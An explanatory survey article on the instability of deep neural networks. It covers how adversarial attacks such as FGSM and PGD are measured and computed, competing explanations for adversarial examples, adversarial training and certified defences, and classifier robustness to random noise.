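# Instability of deep neural networks under adversarial and random perturbations

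## What instability means and how attacks measure it

A deep neural network is unstable when a small change to its input causes a large change in its output. The best-known examples are in image classification. In *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin took a photograph of a peacock that an 18-layer network labelled correctly and computed a change, too faint to see, that made the network label it "scorpion". Researchers have reported comparable failures in networks that reconstruct medical scans, and some mathematicians think instability affects almost every use of deep learning. Whether they are right depends a good deal on how one measures the change and on whether an attacker chooses it or it is random.

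### The network as a function

Once trained, a network is a fixed function F. It takes a list of numbers x (for a grey-scale photograph, one brightness value per pixel) and returns another list, F(x). A classifier returns one score per class, and the label is the class with the highest score. A network for image reconstruction returns a brightness value for every pixel. In the simplest design, the feed-forward network, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants, and applies a non-linear function to every entry, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights and constants.

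A perturbation is a change r added to an input x, so that the network receives x + r. Its size is measured by a norm, written ‖r‖. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the largest-entry norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. The two can differ greatly for the same perturbation. In an image of one million pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, shifting every pixel by 0.01 gives a perturbation of size 0.01 in the largest-entry norm but 10 in the Euclidean norm. Turning one black pixel white gives size 1 in both. A claim that a network withstands perturbations "of size 0.01" therefore means little without a specified norm.

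The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change, ‖F(x + r) − F(x)‖ / ‖r‖, over all inputs and all perturbations. If the constant is 3, a perturbation of size 0.01 can move the output by at most 0.03. A local Lipschitz constant covers only inputs near a given point.

Two functions of two numbers show the difference between stability and instability. Let S(a, b) = (a + b)/2, the average, and let U(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + 100(a − b).

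| Input (a, b) | S | U |
|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.60) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| (0.61, 0.61) | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| (0.61, 0.59) | 0.60 | 2.60 |

The perturbation in the last row has a Euclidean size of about 0.014 and moves U by 2. The ratio, roughly 141, is the Lipschitz constant of U; for S the constant is about 0.71. The perturbation in the middle row has the same size but harms neither function, so direction matters as much as size. S and U agree whenever the two numbers are equal. If every training and test example had that property, both functions would have the same accuracy, so a network can score perfectly on its test set and still be unstable at every point in it.

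Depth can make a network less stable, because the sensitivities of its layers multiply. In the survey, Bastounis and colleagues bound the sensitivity of a feed-forward network by the product of the norms of its weight matrices, multiplied by the steepest slope of the non-linear function once for each layer. With ten weight matrices of norm 2 and slopes of at most 1, the bound is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A given network's actual sensitivity may be far lower.

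No single threshold separates a stable network from an unstable one. Numerical analysts have long called a strong response to small input changes "ill-conditioning", and they judge it against what the task requires. Some response is necessary, since a reconstructed scan ought to change if a tumour appears in the patient. A network that returns zero for every input is perfectly stable but useless, so stability matters only alongside accuracy. *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (Antun, Renna et al., 2019) also applies the word "instability" to networks that wash out a small added detail, and to networks whose images get worse when the scanner supplies more data. Washing out a detail is, strictly, the opposite fault, since the output changes too little. A Lipschitz constant measures instability in the narrower sense, where a small change in the input produces a large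 change in the output.

### An attack is a search

An adversarial attack searches for a small input perturbation that most degrades a network's output. Unlike training, it varies the input and keeps the weights fixed. For a classifier and an input x, the attacker looks for the smallest perturbation r, in a chosen norm, such that the classifier labels x + r differently from x.

Image reconstruction has no labels to flip, so the attacker needs another target. Write y = Ax for the measurements that a scanner takes of an object x, with the matrix A describing the scanner, and f for the network that turns measurements back into an image. One could ask for the smallest r that shifts the reconstruction by at least some amount δ, but for a given δ there may be no such r. Antun and colleagues instead maximise

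½‖f(y + Ar) − f(y)‖² − (λ/2)‖r‖²,

where the number λ sets a price on the size of the perturbation. The search starts from a small random r. Back-propagation, the same routine that computes gradients during training, shows in which direction r should move to raise this quantity fastest. The algorithm takes a step that way, carries over part of the previous step as momentum, and repeats. Stopping early yields fainter perturbations. In a variant of the test the true image x replaces f(y) in the formula, and on one MRI network this substitution alone produced visibly different artefacts.

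The search finds a local maximum. Because the network is non-linear, finding the global maximum is impossible in practice even for small problems, as Antun and colleagues concede. The worst-case perturbation, meaning the most damaging one within a size limit, therefore remains unknown, and an attack only approximates it. A successful attack proves instability at that input, but a failed one may mean either that the network is stable there or that the search was poor. Only a mathematical bound on the output change can show which is true.

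### Existence, search and chance

People who say that a network is "vulnerable" may mean that a damaging perturbation exists, that an attacker can find one, or that ordinary noise is likely to produce one. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

A search may fail to find a damaging perturbation even when one exists. If a function equals zero everywhere except on one extremely narrow spike, a damaging perturbation exists near the spike, but the gradient is zero everywhere else and gives the search no direction to follow. The survey by Bastounis and colleagues tabulates twelve theoretical results on vulnerable classifiers, and only seven of them come with an algorithm for the attack. The search also depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the weights and can compute gradients directly, while a black-box attacker has to estimate the gradients by feeding in slightly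 altered inputs, or build a substitute network and attack that.

A random perturbation, unlike an adversarial one, is drawn from a distribution that does not depend on the network, such as Gaussian noise. Suppose a function adds up one million inputs, each with a weight of +1 or −1. An attacker who can shift each input by 0.001 matches the sign of each shift to the sign of its weight, and the output moves by 1,000. If coin tosses choose the signs instead, the shifts mostly cancel, and the output typically moves by about 1. The two perturbations are the same size in either norm, but their effects differ by a factor of a thousand, the square root of the number of inputs. Real networks are not linear, but smooth functions respond almost linearly to small enough changes, and in high dimension a random direction is nearly always close to perpendicular to the damaging one.

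Testing a system with random noise alone is therefore not enough, as the survey points out. Nor does a successful attack show how often the failure would occur without an attacker. Antun and colleagues left that question open for medical imaging, suggesting that large statistical tests might show the artefacts to be infrequent, in which case instability need not rule out the use of deep learning. A fair comparison of random and worst-case perturbations also has to give both the same norm. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per pixel looks slight, but over a million pixels its Euclidean norm is about 10.

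### Decision problems and continuous problems

Some instability is unavoidable because the correct answer jumps. "Is there a cat in this image?" is a decision problem, so the answer can only be yes or no. Suppose a photograph of a cat on a sofa fades into a photograph of the empty sofa over a thousand steps, with no pixel changing by more than 0.001 per step. The correct answer changes from yes to no, so it must flip between two neighbouring steps. Even a perfect classifier would change its answer there under a perturbation of size 0.001. Because of this jump, the true function has no finite Lipschitz constant, and a flipped label does not by itself show that a network is at fault.

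A network makes an error when a perturbation changes its label for a point but not the true label. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) make this precise in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* by considering data sets in which any two distinct points lie at least 2δ apart in the largest-entry norm, and the true label stays the same under every perturbation smaller than δ. On such data, if the network labels a point correctly and a perturbation smaller than δ changes that label, the new label is wrong. Nobody has a formula for the true label of a photograph, so researchers rely on the human eye and reason that a change nobody can see cannot have changed what the photograph shows.

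In high dimensions, even the correct classification rule can be unstable. The survey gives an example in which points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, and the label depends only on the hemisphere. In two or three dimensions, most points are well away from the equator. In a million dimensions, at least 99.9% of them are within about 0.032 of it, although two random points are typically about 1.4 apart. A tiny move can therefore take nearly every point into the other class. Photographs are not evenly spread over a sphere, so the example shows only that the classification problem itself can cause instability, not that it does so in real classifiers.

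Recovering an image is a different sort of task because the correct answer is a picture, which can change gradually, without sudden jumps. In an inverse problem, one has measurements y = Ax + e, where e is noise, and wants the object x. In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), A records a selection of the image's spatial frequencies. The answer can still be very sensitive to small changes in the measurements. If the scanner shrinks some feature of the object a thousandfold, any method that restores the feature to full strength also magnifies the noise in it a thousandfold. But Antun and colleagues argue that, for MRI, some methods are accurate and depend continuously on the measurements, which is why they call the instability of networks on the same task "paradoxical".

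The universal approximation theorem states that neural networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, provided that their non-linear function is not a polynomial. Suppose that a stable reconstruction method has Lipschitz constant L and that a network stays within η of it everywhere in the region. A perturbation of size ‖r‖ changes the method's output by at most L‖r‖, and the network can differ from the method by up to η both before and after the perturbation. The network's output therefore changes by at most L‖r‖ + 2η. So if a stable method exists, a nearly as stable network exists too. If training still produces an unstable network, a jump in the correct answer cannot explain the instability.

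This reasoning requires a stable method, so Antun and colleagues run every test alongside a benchmark from sparse regularisation. This classical approach picks, from the images that fit the data, one with few non-zero coefficients in a fixed representation. If the benchmark remains stable under a perturbation and the network does not, they attribute the failure to the network rather than to ill-conditioning of the problem.

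### The claim of universality

*Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* (Colbrook, Antun and Hansen, 2021) opens with the broad claim that instability is "a phenomenon that seems universal and present in all of the applications listed above", which are image classification, voice recognition, automated medical diagnosis and image reconstruction, and also in most new AI technologies. It adds that instabilities "can be present even in random cases and not just worst-case scenarios". The preprint's own theorems concern which stable networks an algorithm can compute. The version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* (Colbrook, Antun and Hansen, 2022), states the paradox in its summary that training algorithms find unstable networks although stable ones exist.

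Other statements from the same group of researchers are stronger. The abstract of Colbrook's October 2021 talk, *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* (Colbrook, 2021), calls instability a universal phenomenon, without the qualifier "seems". Bastounis and colleagues write of networks that become universally unstable in virtually any application, though they are discussing only classification. Antun and colleagues were more cautious in 2019. They tested six reconstruction networks and judged the sample too small for a conclusion about all architectures. The preprint's hedged wording is the fairest to test. It contains three assertions, and each application needs to be checked against all three because it can support one and contradict another.

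**Instability appears in every application.** The preprint cites five works for this claim, on image classifiers, image reconstruction, medical machine learning and the theory of attacks. Its list of applications includes voice recognition, but none of these works examines speech recognition. The list doesn't name language models or weather forecasting, which are covered only by the phrase "most" new AI technologies. An accurate network that withstood a determined search for destabilizing perturbations would be evidence against the claim, and a proof that the network is stable would be much stronger evidence.

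**The instability comes from the networks, not from the problems.** Colbrook and colleagues ask why deep learning produces unstable methods even where stable and accurate networks provably exist. In *Mathematical paradoxes unearth the boundaries of AI*, their summary for general readers, they say that instability seems to arise even on problems that classical methods are known to solve stably. Evidence that the network is the source must include another method that is both stable and accurate on the same inputs or, for a classifier, good reason to think that the true label did not change.

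The only support cited for the claim that random inputs can trigger instability is an earlier preprint, with Antun and Hansen among its authors. The phrase "can be present" is also weak, because one unlucky draw of noise would satisfy it. A hospital or forecasting centre needs to know how often noise of a realistic kind and size causes a serious error.

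## Image classifiers and invisible changes

Researchers have studied instability longest in image classifiers, where most of the standard attacks originated. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made networks mislabel every image they tried by altering the images so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. Simpler classifiers had failed before. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the first known instances to 1988 and cites 2004 work on fooling linear classifiers in spam filters. The 2013 result was puzzling because the networks generalised well to unfamiliar images but failed on near-identical copies of them.

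### The first attacks on deep networks

Szegedy and colleagues picked a wrong label l and looked for the perturbation r with the smallest Euclidean norm that makes the network assign l to x + r, while every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised

c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

instead. The loss is low when the network gives label l a high probability, and the number c sets how heavily the size of the perturbation counts. For a given c, a gradient-based optimisation routine called L-BFGS finds a good r. A second search, over c, then looks for a perturbation that is small but still produces the wrong label.

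"Intriguing properties of neural networks" describes a search for small changes to an image that make a network misclassify it. The search was run on several networks and succeeded on every sample and every network. The smallest networks classified the handwritten digits of MNIST, in images of 28 by 28 pixels. AlexNet sorted the photographs of ImageNet into 1,000 classes. QuocNet, with about a billion parameters, had learned from some ten million unlabelled YouTube images. For AlexNet, the root-mean-square change per pixel averaged about 0.0065 over 64 images, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. That is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital photograph. In the paper's AlexNet examples, the network labelled every altered photograph "ostrich".

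The MNIST digits needed a larger change. One network with two hidden layers had a test error of 1.64%, but changing the pixels by an average of 0.058, about 15 brightness steps, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero.

Szegedy and colleagues then tested the altered digits on networks they had not used in the search. They split the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 digits. They trained networks A and B, which had layers of different sizes, on the same half. Network C had the same design as A, but they trained it on the other half. The table gives the share of test digits that each network misclassified.

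| Change to the test digits | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools A (0.062 per pixel) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same change, enlarged to 0.1 per pixel | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Gaussian noise of 0.1 per pixel | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

A perturbation made for A clearly affects C, although the two networks share no training images, so the instability can't be a quirk of one training run. But transfer was modest until the perturbation grew. C's error rate was 5.9%, not far above the 2.4% caused by Gaussian noise of 0.06 per pixel. Black-box attacks through a substitute network depend on this transfer.

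The same work bounded the sensitivity of AlexNet layer by layer. The bounds for its eight main layers range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000, excluding the network's normalisation steps. Szegedy and colleagues point out that a small bound would have ruled out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that they exist.

### One large step or many small ones

The original search was too slow to use on a whole training set. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

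r = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here J is the loss that training minimises, θ stands for the network's weights and y is the correct label. The attacker runs the image through the network and uses back-propagation to find the slope of the loss with respect to each input value. The attacker then uses only the sign of each slope, adding ε to the value where the slope is positive and subtracting it where the slope is negative. If an image had three values with slopes 0.3, −0.02 and 0.0001, and ε were 0.007, the perturbation would be (0.007, −0.007, 0.007), and the loss would rise by roughly 0.007 × (0.3 + 0.02 + 0.0001), or 0.0022. Even the value with almost no influence moves by the full amount, because the limit applies to each value separately.

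The method changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large network of the time, gave to an ImageNet photograph, using ε = 0.007, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 to attack a maxout network, whose units each return the largest of several linear functions. It misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A similar network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, misclassified 87.15% at ε = 0.1. The MNIST changes are visible, since they are a quarter of the brightness range. Goodfellow and colleagues defend them by arguing that each MNIST pixel records little more than ink or no ink, and that people still read the digits easily. The digits therefore keep their true labels, but claims about imperceptible changes have to rest on the photographs.

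The fast method takes a single step, which works best if the slope at the original image stays the same all the way to the limit. Suppose one input value a starts at 0 and can move by at most 1, and the loss is a(1.2 − a). The slope at 0 is positive, so the fast method jumps to a = 1, where the loss is 0.2. Steps of 0.2, with the slope recalculated each time, would stop at a = 0.6, where the loss is 0.36. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) recounts that Kurakin and colleagues reported an error of 63–69% on ImageNet with the fast method for every ε from 2 to 32, so making the perturbation sixteen times as large added at most a few percentage points. Similar overshooting may explain this result.

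Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an attack that takes small steps. Madry and colleagues introduced its standard form, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls PGD arguably the most widely used attack that relies only on gradients.

1. Start at a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the cost at the current image.
3. Move every value by a small amount α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
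4. Return any value that has strayed more than ε from the original to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

With a limit of ε = 8/255 and a step size of α = 2/255, a pixel value that starts at its original level and moves in the same direction at every step reaches the limit after four steps. A fifth step moves it 10/255 from its original level, and the projection brings it back to 8/255 from that level.

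Madry and colleagues ran projected gradient descent (PGD) from many random starting points and found that the runs ended in local maxima with similar loss values. According to *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023), they concluded that PGD is the strongest attack possible with gradients alone. The agreement between runs is good evidence for that but not proof, and PGD still gives only a lower limit on the damage an attack can do.

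### Is the network too linear?

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets scattered densely through the space of images, as rational numbers lie among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions.

A linear classifier computes a score w·x, a weighted sum of the input values. As in the earlier example with a million inputs, an attacker does the most damage by matching every shift to the sign of its weight, or to the opposite sign to lower the score. If each value moves by ε, the score shifts by εmn, where n is the number of input values and m is the average absolute weight. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 input values. With an average weight of 0.01 and a change of 1/255 per value, the score shifts by

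0.01 × 150,528 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

In a two-class classifier that converts its score to a probability with the logistic function, a shift of 5.9 in the score takes the correct class from 95% to about 5%. More pixels would increase the effect, while the perturbation's largest-entry norm would remain 1/255.

The argument implies that even models without depth should be vulnerable, and they are. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a purely linear classifier, to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on digits attacked with ε = 0.25. For deep networks, they tracked the class scores while increasing a perturbation in the direction of the gradient's sign. The scores changed along nearly straight segments, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of perturbation sizes, which does not fit the idea that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets.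 They also ruled out some other explanations. For example, averaging twelve networks should reduce the effect of their individual quirks, but the ensemble still misclassified 91.1% of attacked digits.

Linearity may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If different networks learn nearly the same linear function, they should make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues created adversarial images for a maxout network and tested them on a linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, which responds only to inputs near a stored centre and so behaves much less linearly, the figure was 54.3%.

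*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as "currently generally accepted" but preferred a geometric one, in which the boundary between two classes is tilted so that it passes close to the data. One weakness of the linear argument is that it counts only how the perturbation's effect grows with the number of inputs, n. The ordinary score w·x is also a sum of n terms and may grow as well. The shift matters relative to the score, and that ratio depends on the weights. The 2013 experiments already contained evidence for this. Szegedy and colleagues had trained three linear classifiers on the same 784 pixels with increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The average change needed to fool them rose from 0.062 to 0.1 and then to 0.14, while test error rose from 7.4% to 9.4% and then to 20%.

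The function U from the opening section shows how this can happen. It puts a weight of 100 on the difference a − b, and training on examples where a = b does not reduce that weight unless weight decay is used.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges the linear explanation more directly. Many modern networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space splits into regions and the network is exactly linear inside each. The paper computed those regions along straight lines from an image. The image and its attacked copy lay in different regions, whereas the linear explanation, taken literally, requires them to lie in the same one. The line towards the attacked copy also crossed more boundaries than lines in random directions did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the explanation. It certainly refutes the strict version, but a looser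 version could survive, since a path with many slight bends may still be nearly straight overall. However, PGD's advantage over single-step attacks shows that the bends matter.

Even the loose version of the linearity explanation leaves open why training arrives at fragile weights. Goodfellow and colleagues stress that a network with a hidden layer can represent functions that resist attack. Part of their answer is that designers choose nearly linear units because gradient methods train them easily. Radial basis function networks misclassified 55.4% of attacked digits, but their average confidence in those errors was only 1.2%. The group could not train deeper versions that resisted attack without high error on the training set.

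### Patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial examples to patterns in the data. In their account, images contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. People don't notice these patterns, but a network trained only for accuracy tends to use them because they improve its predictions.

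A standard toy example shows how small changes to many features can make an accurate classifier fail. Let the label y be +1 or −1. One clear feature equals the label 90% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Another 1,000 faint features each equal 0.1y plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single faint feature has the right sign only 54% of the time, but the sum of all 1,000 has the right sign 99.9% of the time, so a classifier that uses the sum is more accurate than one that uses the clear feature. If an attacker shifts every faint feature by 0.2 against the label, the mean of each becomes −0.1y, and the sum has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses the clear feature is still right 90% of the time, because a shift of 0.2 cannot turn 1 into −1.

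In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such patterns exist in real images. They attacked each training image until a standard network assigned it to another class, then kept the new label, so a picture of a dog with a faint perturbation might be labelled "cat". These labels look wrong to a person, but a new network trained only on these images classified unaltered test images well. The perturbations must therefore have carried information about the real classes. In a companion experiment, they built training images that kept only the features that survive attack, and ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network.

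*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how much this establishes, because the altered data sets came from features that a network had learned from labelled images, and those features may not be useful outside such supervised learning. The transfer results of 2013 raise a further doubt. If the smallest perturbation that fools one network consisted of patterns that truly predict the label, it should usually fool a second network trained on other digits, but it fooled network C in only 5.9% of cases. The enlarged perturbation fooled network C far more often, so the two networks may share patterns but weight them differently. Still, some of what a minimal attack exploits seems specific to the network under attack.

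If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the second part of the universality claim, that instability comes from networks and not from problems, needs qualifying. The network has done what training rewarded, using real statistical evidence in the data. Misclassifying the perturbed dog is an error by any standard people care about, because the image still shows a dog, but an ideal learner given the same images and goal would make the same error.

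### Features that share neurons

A more recent explanation, studied in 2025, is that features interfere with one another because a layer often has to represent more features than it has neurons, so they share neurons. Suppose two neurons store three features as arrows 120 degrees apart. Activating one feature by 1 then changes the reading of each of the others by −0.5, even though nothing about them in the image has changed. In a larger layer, much smaller overlaps can still add up. If 1,000 features each overlap with "dog" by −0.05, an attacker who raises each of them by 0.02 lowers the reading for "dog" by 1.

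The interference explanation uses the same arithmetic as the linear explanation, but applies it to features inside the network instead of pixels. It would also explain why attacks transfer between networks, if networks trained on similar data arranged their features similarly. Interference may make deep networks more vulnerable, but it cannot explain why the logistic regression that confused 3s and 7s and the three linear classifiers of 2013 also failed, since they had no hidden neurons for features to share.

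Nobody has shown that a single cause explains every case. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a theoretical paper, still describes earlier theories as "some attempts to explain the phenomenon".

### One perturbation for many images

The attacks above compute a new perturbation for each image, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed that this is often unnecessary. According to NIST, they constructed small perturbations that each cause a misclassification when added to most images. These perturbations are called universal because they work across images, not because instability is universal across applications.

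The algorithm goes through a sample of images one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation v does not fool the network on an image, the algorithm computes the smallest extra change that moves the image across the boundary into another class, adds this to v, and shrinks v back to the size limit if necessary. It keeps going through the sample until v fools the network on a large enough share of the images.

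Universal perturbations are expected for a linear classifier. In the earlier experiment, the worst perturbation of a 3 depends only on the weights, so the same pattern works for every 3. Goodfellow and colleagues had already concluded that a perturbation's direction matters more than the image it is applied to. NIST adds that universal perturbations also transfer between network architectures, which suggests that networks trained for the same task have similar decision boundaries.

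A universal perturbation makes an attack easier, since the attacker can prepare it in advance. NIST describes attacks that other researchers made with physical objects, such as printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition and black and white stickers that make a classifier misread road signs. These are serious security failures but weaker evidence of instability in the sense used here, because the changes are visible and alter a few pixels by a lot.

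In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues extended adversarial attacks to classifiers that diagnose disease from medical images. The methods apply directly, since a diagnostic network is an image classifier with different labels. Checking that a perturbation has not changed the correct answer is harder than with everyday photos, because only a specialist can tell whether a scan still shows the same disease.

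### Training on attacked images

The most direct defence is to attack the network during training and teach it the correct answers. Adversarial training chooses the weights θ that minimise the average, over the training examples, of

max J(θ, x + r, y), taken over all r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε.

*Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) describes adversarial training as two nested steps. In the inner step, an attack such as PGD searches for the perturbation of each image that raises the loss most. In the outer step, training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. The attack has to run again for each update, because perturbations that caused errors with the old weights may not do so with the new ones.

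Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version of adversarial training, using their single-step attack and giving equal weight to clean and attacked digits. This reduced their maxout network's error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, though its average confidence in the remaining errors was still 81.4%. Networks trained instead on random perturbations of the same size misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of attacked digits, depending on how the noise was drawn.

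In this case, the vulnerability comes mainly from the training. The resistant network was of the same kind as the vulnerable one and learned from the same digits, and only the training objective differed. Size also matters. Goodfellow and colleagues had to enlarge the layers from 240 units to 1,600 to get their best results, and Madry and colleagues, who trained with PGD, made their networks ten times as large. *Finite Gaussian Neurons* attributes the need for larger networks to the more complicated boundaries they must fit to classify a whole neighbourhood of each image correctly.

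Adversarial training requires a lot of computation. A seven-step attack needs seven gradient computations before the one that updates the weights, so training takes about eight times as long as usual for the same number of updates. Madry and colleagues used between 7 and 100 steps.

Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on unmodified inputs. On MNIST it instead lowered the error on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, and to an average of 0.78% in the larger network. NIST nevertheless lists decreased accuracy as a limitation of adversarial training and describes an "inherent trade-off between robustness and accuracy". The toy example above has this trade-off. Adversarial training would push a classifier away from the 1,000 faint features and towards the clear one, so its accuracy under attack would rise from almost nothing to 90%, while its accuracy on unmodified inputs would fall from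 99.9% to 90%. But this loss depends on the numbers chosen for the example. If the clear feature were always right, the classifier could ignore the faint ones without losing accuracy. The trade-off is therefore not inherent to every data set, and the size of the loss depends on how much of the predictive information in the images is fragile.

### How far the defences can be trusted

The usual measure of a defence is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within a size limit. Goodfellow and colleagues raised their network's robust accuracy from 10.6% to 82.1%, but the second figure depends on the attack, which took only one step. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* notes that the multi-step attack PGD has its greatest advantage over the single-step method against networks trained to be robust.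 The 82.1% is therefore an upper bound on the network's accuracy under the worst perturbation of the permitted size, and the true figure may well have been lower.

NIST writes that researchers have repeatedly tested defences against relatively weak attacks, and that stronger attacks then broke them. It recommends testing with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. In the 2025 edition of its AI attack taxonomy, NIST also notes a lack of reliable benchmarks for judging defences, according to SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*.

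Two other approaches aim for guarantees that no later attack could overturn. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common label. If that label leads by enough, a theorem ensures that no perturbation below a certain size can change it. Because the lead is estimated from a sample, the guarantee has a small, chosen probability of being wrong. Formal verification tries to prove from the network's weights that the label stays the same for all images close to the original. NIST counts both among the most promising directions, alongside adversarial training, but finds that smoothing lowers accuracy and verification needs too much computation.

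Apostol Vassilev, who co-wrote the taxonomy, told SC Media that the 2025 edition sets out the theoretical barriers to robust AI so that organisations will "look for alternative mechanisms for hardening their infrastructure". NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition on 9 November, with comments open until 18 December. The draft mainly covers attacks on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. It describes methods for mitigating attacks and for managing the consequences of those that succeed.

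## Image classifiers under random noise

The claim that random inputs can trigger instability is about noise that isn't chosen to fool the network, such as the noise that cameras, sensors and transmission add to images. A classifier's response to noise depends mainly on how far the image is from the nearest decision boundary, the surface where the network's label changes, and on how flat that surface is.

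### Noise near a flat boundary

Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat and lies at Euclidean distance r. An attacker who knows the direction to the nearest boundary point can change the label with a perturbation only slightly longer than r.

Now add Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each of the d input values. Movement parallel to a flat boundary brings the image no closer to it, so only the component of the noise that points at the boundary matters. That component is a weighted sum of the d noise values, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. Such a sum is again Gaussian with standard deviation s, whatever the direction and however large d is. The noise therefore crosses the boundary with probability

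Φ(−r/s),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t.

The length of the noise depends on the dimension d, although d doesn't appear in this formula. The squared length is a sum of d terms that average s² each, so the length is close to s√d.

If noise with s = 0.1 changes the label of a colour photograph with d = 150,528 input values 1% of the time, the boundary lies at a distance of 2.33 × 0.1, or about 0.23, because Φ(−2.33) is about 0.01. The noise has a length of 0.1 × 388, or about 39, which is roughly 167 times the distance to the boundary. A perturbation of length 0.23 spread evenly over the photograph would change each value by about 0.15 of a brightness step, whereas the noise changes a typical value by about 25 steps and is clearly visible as grain.

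If the noise is only as long as the attack, s becomes r/√d and the crossing probability becomes Φ(−√d). For this photograph that is Φ(−388), which has more than 32,000 zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit. Random noise of the attack's length therefore practically never moves an image across a flat boundary. Much longer noise can, and a 1% failure rate is not negligible for a system that processes millions of images.

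### Curved boundaries

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) distinguished robustness to noise from robustness to attack, using linear and quadratic classifiers as examples. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the comparison to non-linear classifiers in general. It measures how far an image must move along a random direction, forwards or backwards, before its label changes. In d dimensions, the component of a random unit vector perpendicular to a flat boundary is typically only about 1/√d, so the distance to the boundary along that direction is about √d times the shortest distance. The boundaries of deep networks are not flat, so the calculation also needs an argument about curvature.

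The curvature of a decision boundary can be measured using the largest ball that fits on one side of the boundary while touching it at a given point. If R is the radius of the smallest of these balls, over all points and both sides, the curvature is 1/R. A flat boundary has curvature zero.

By a rough calculation, the √d law holds if R is much larger than dr/2. An image that moves a distance of √d·r in a random direction moves almost entirely sideways. Over a sideways distance t, a sphere of radius R bends away from its tangent plane by about t²/(2R), which here is dr²/(2R), and this must be small compared with r. The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues requires an even larger R, at least 5dr times a constant greater than 1. For the photograph above, R would have to be more than 750,000 times the distance to the boundary.

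R is hard to measure for a real network. In two-dimensional slices that Fawzi and colleagues drew through three classifiers, the boundaries were nearly flat except where several classes meet. This is encouraging, but a slice shows the bending in only one plane.

They ran their numerical test on what they call semi-random noise, where the attacker may search for the most damaging perturbation, but only within a randomly chosen subspace of m dimensions. The theory predicts that the shortest successful perturbation is √(d/m) times as long as the shortest unrestricted one. With m equal to 1% of d, that factor is 10. For VGG-19, a large ImageNet network, the measured length averaged 1.04 times the prediction over 1,000 images. For three other combinations of network and data set, the ratio was between 1.04 and 1.10, although individual results varied more on the small MNIST images.

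The agreement supports the law for restricted searches, but the evidence for purely random directions is weaker because the theorem requires a flatter decision boundary as m falls. When Fawzi and colleagues checked the theorem's condition using the curvature from some of their slices, it held for m of about d/1,000, which would be roughly 150 dimensions for the photograph, but not for a single direction. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) later derived bounds for other kinds of noise, including sparse noise and the rounding of pixel values, and reported that the bounds accurately predicted the behaviour of leading image classifiers.

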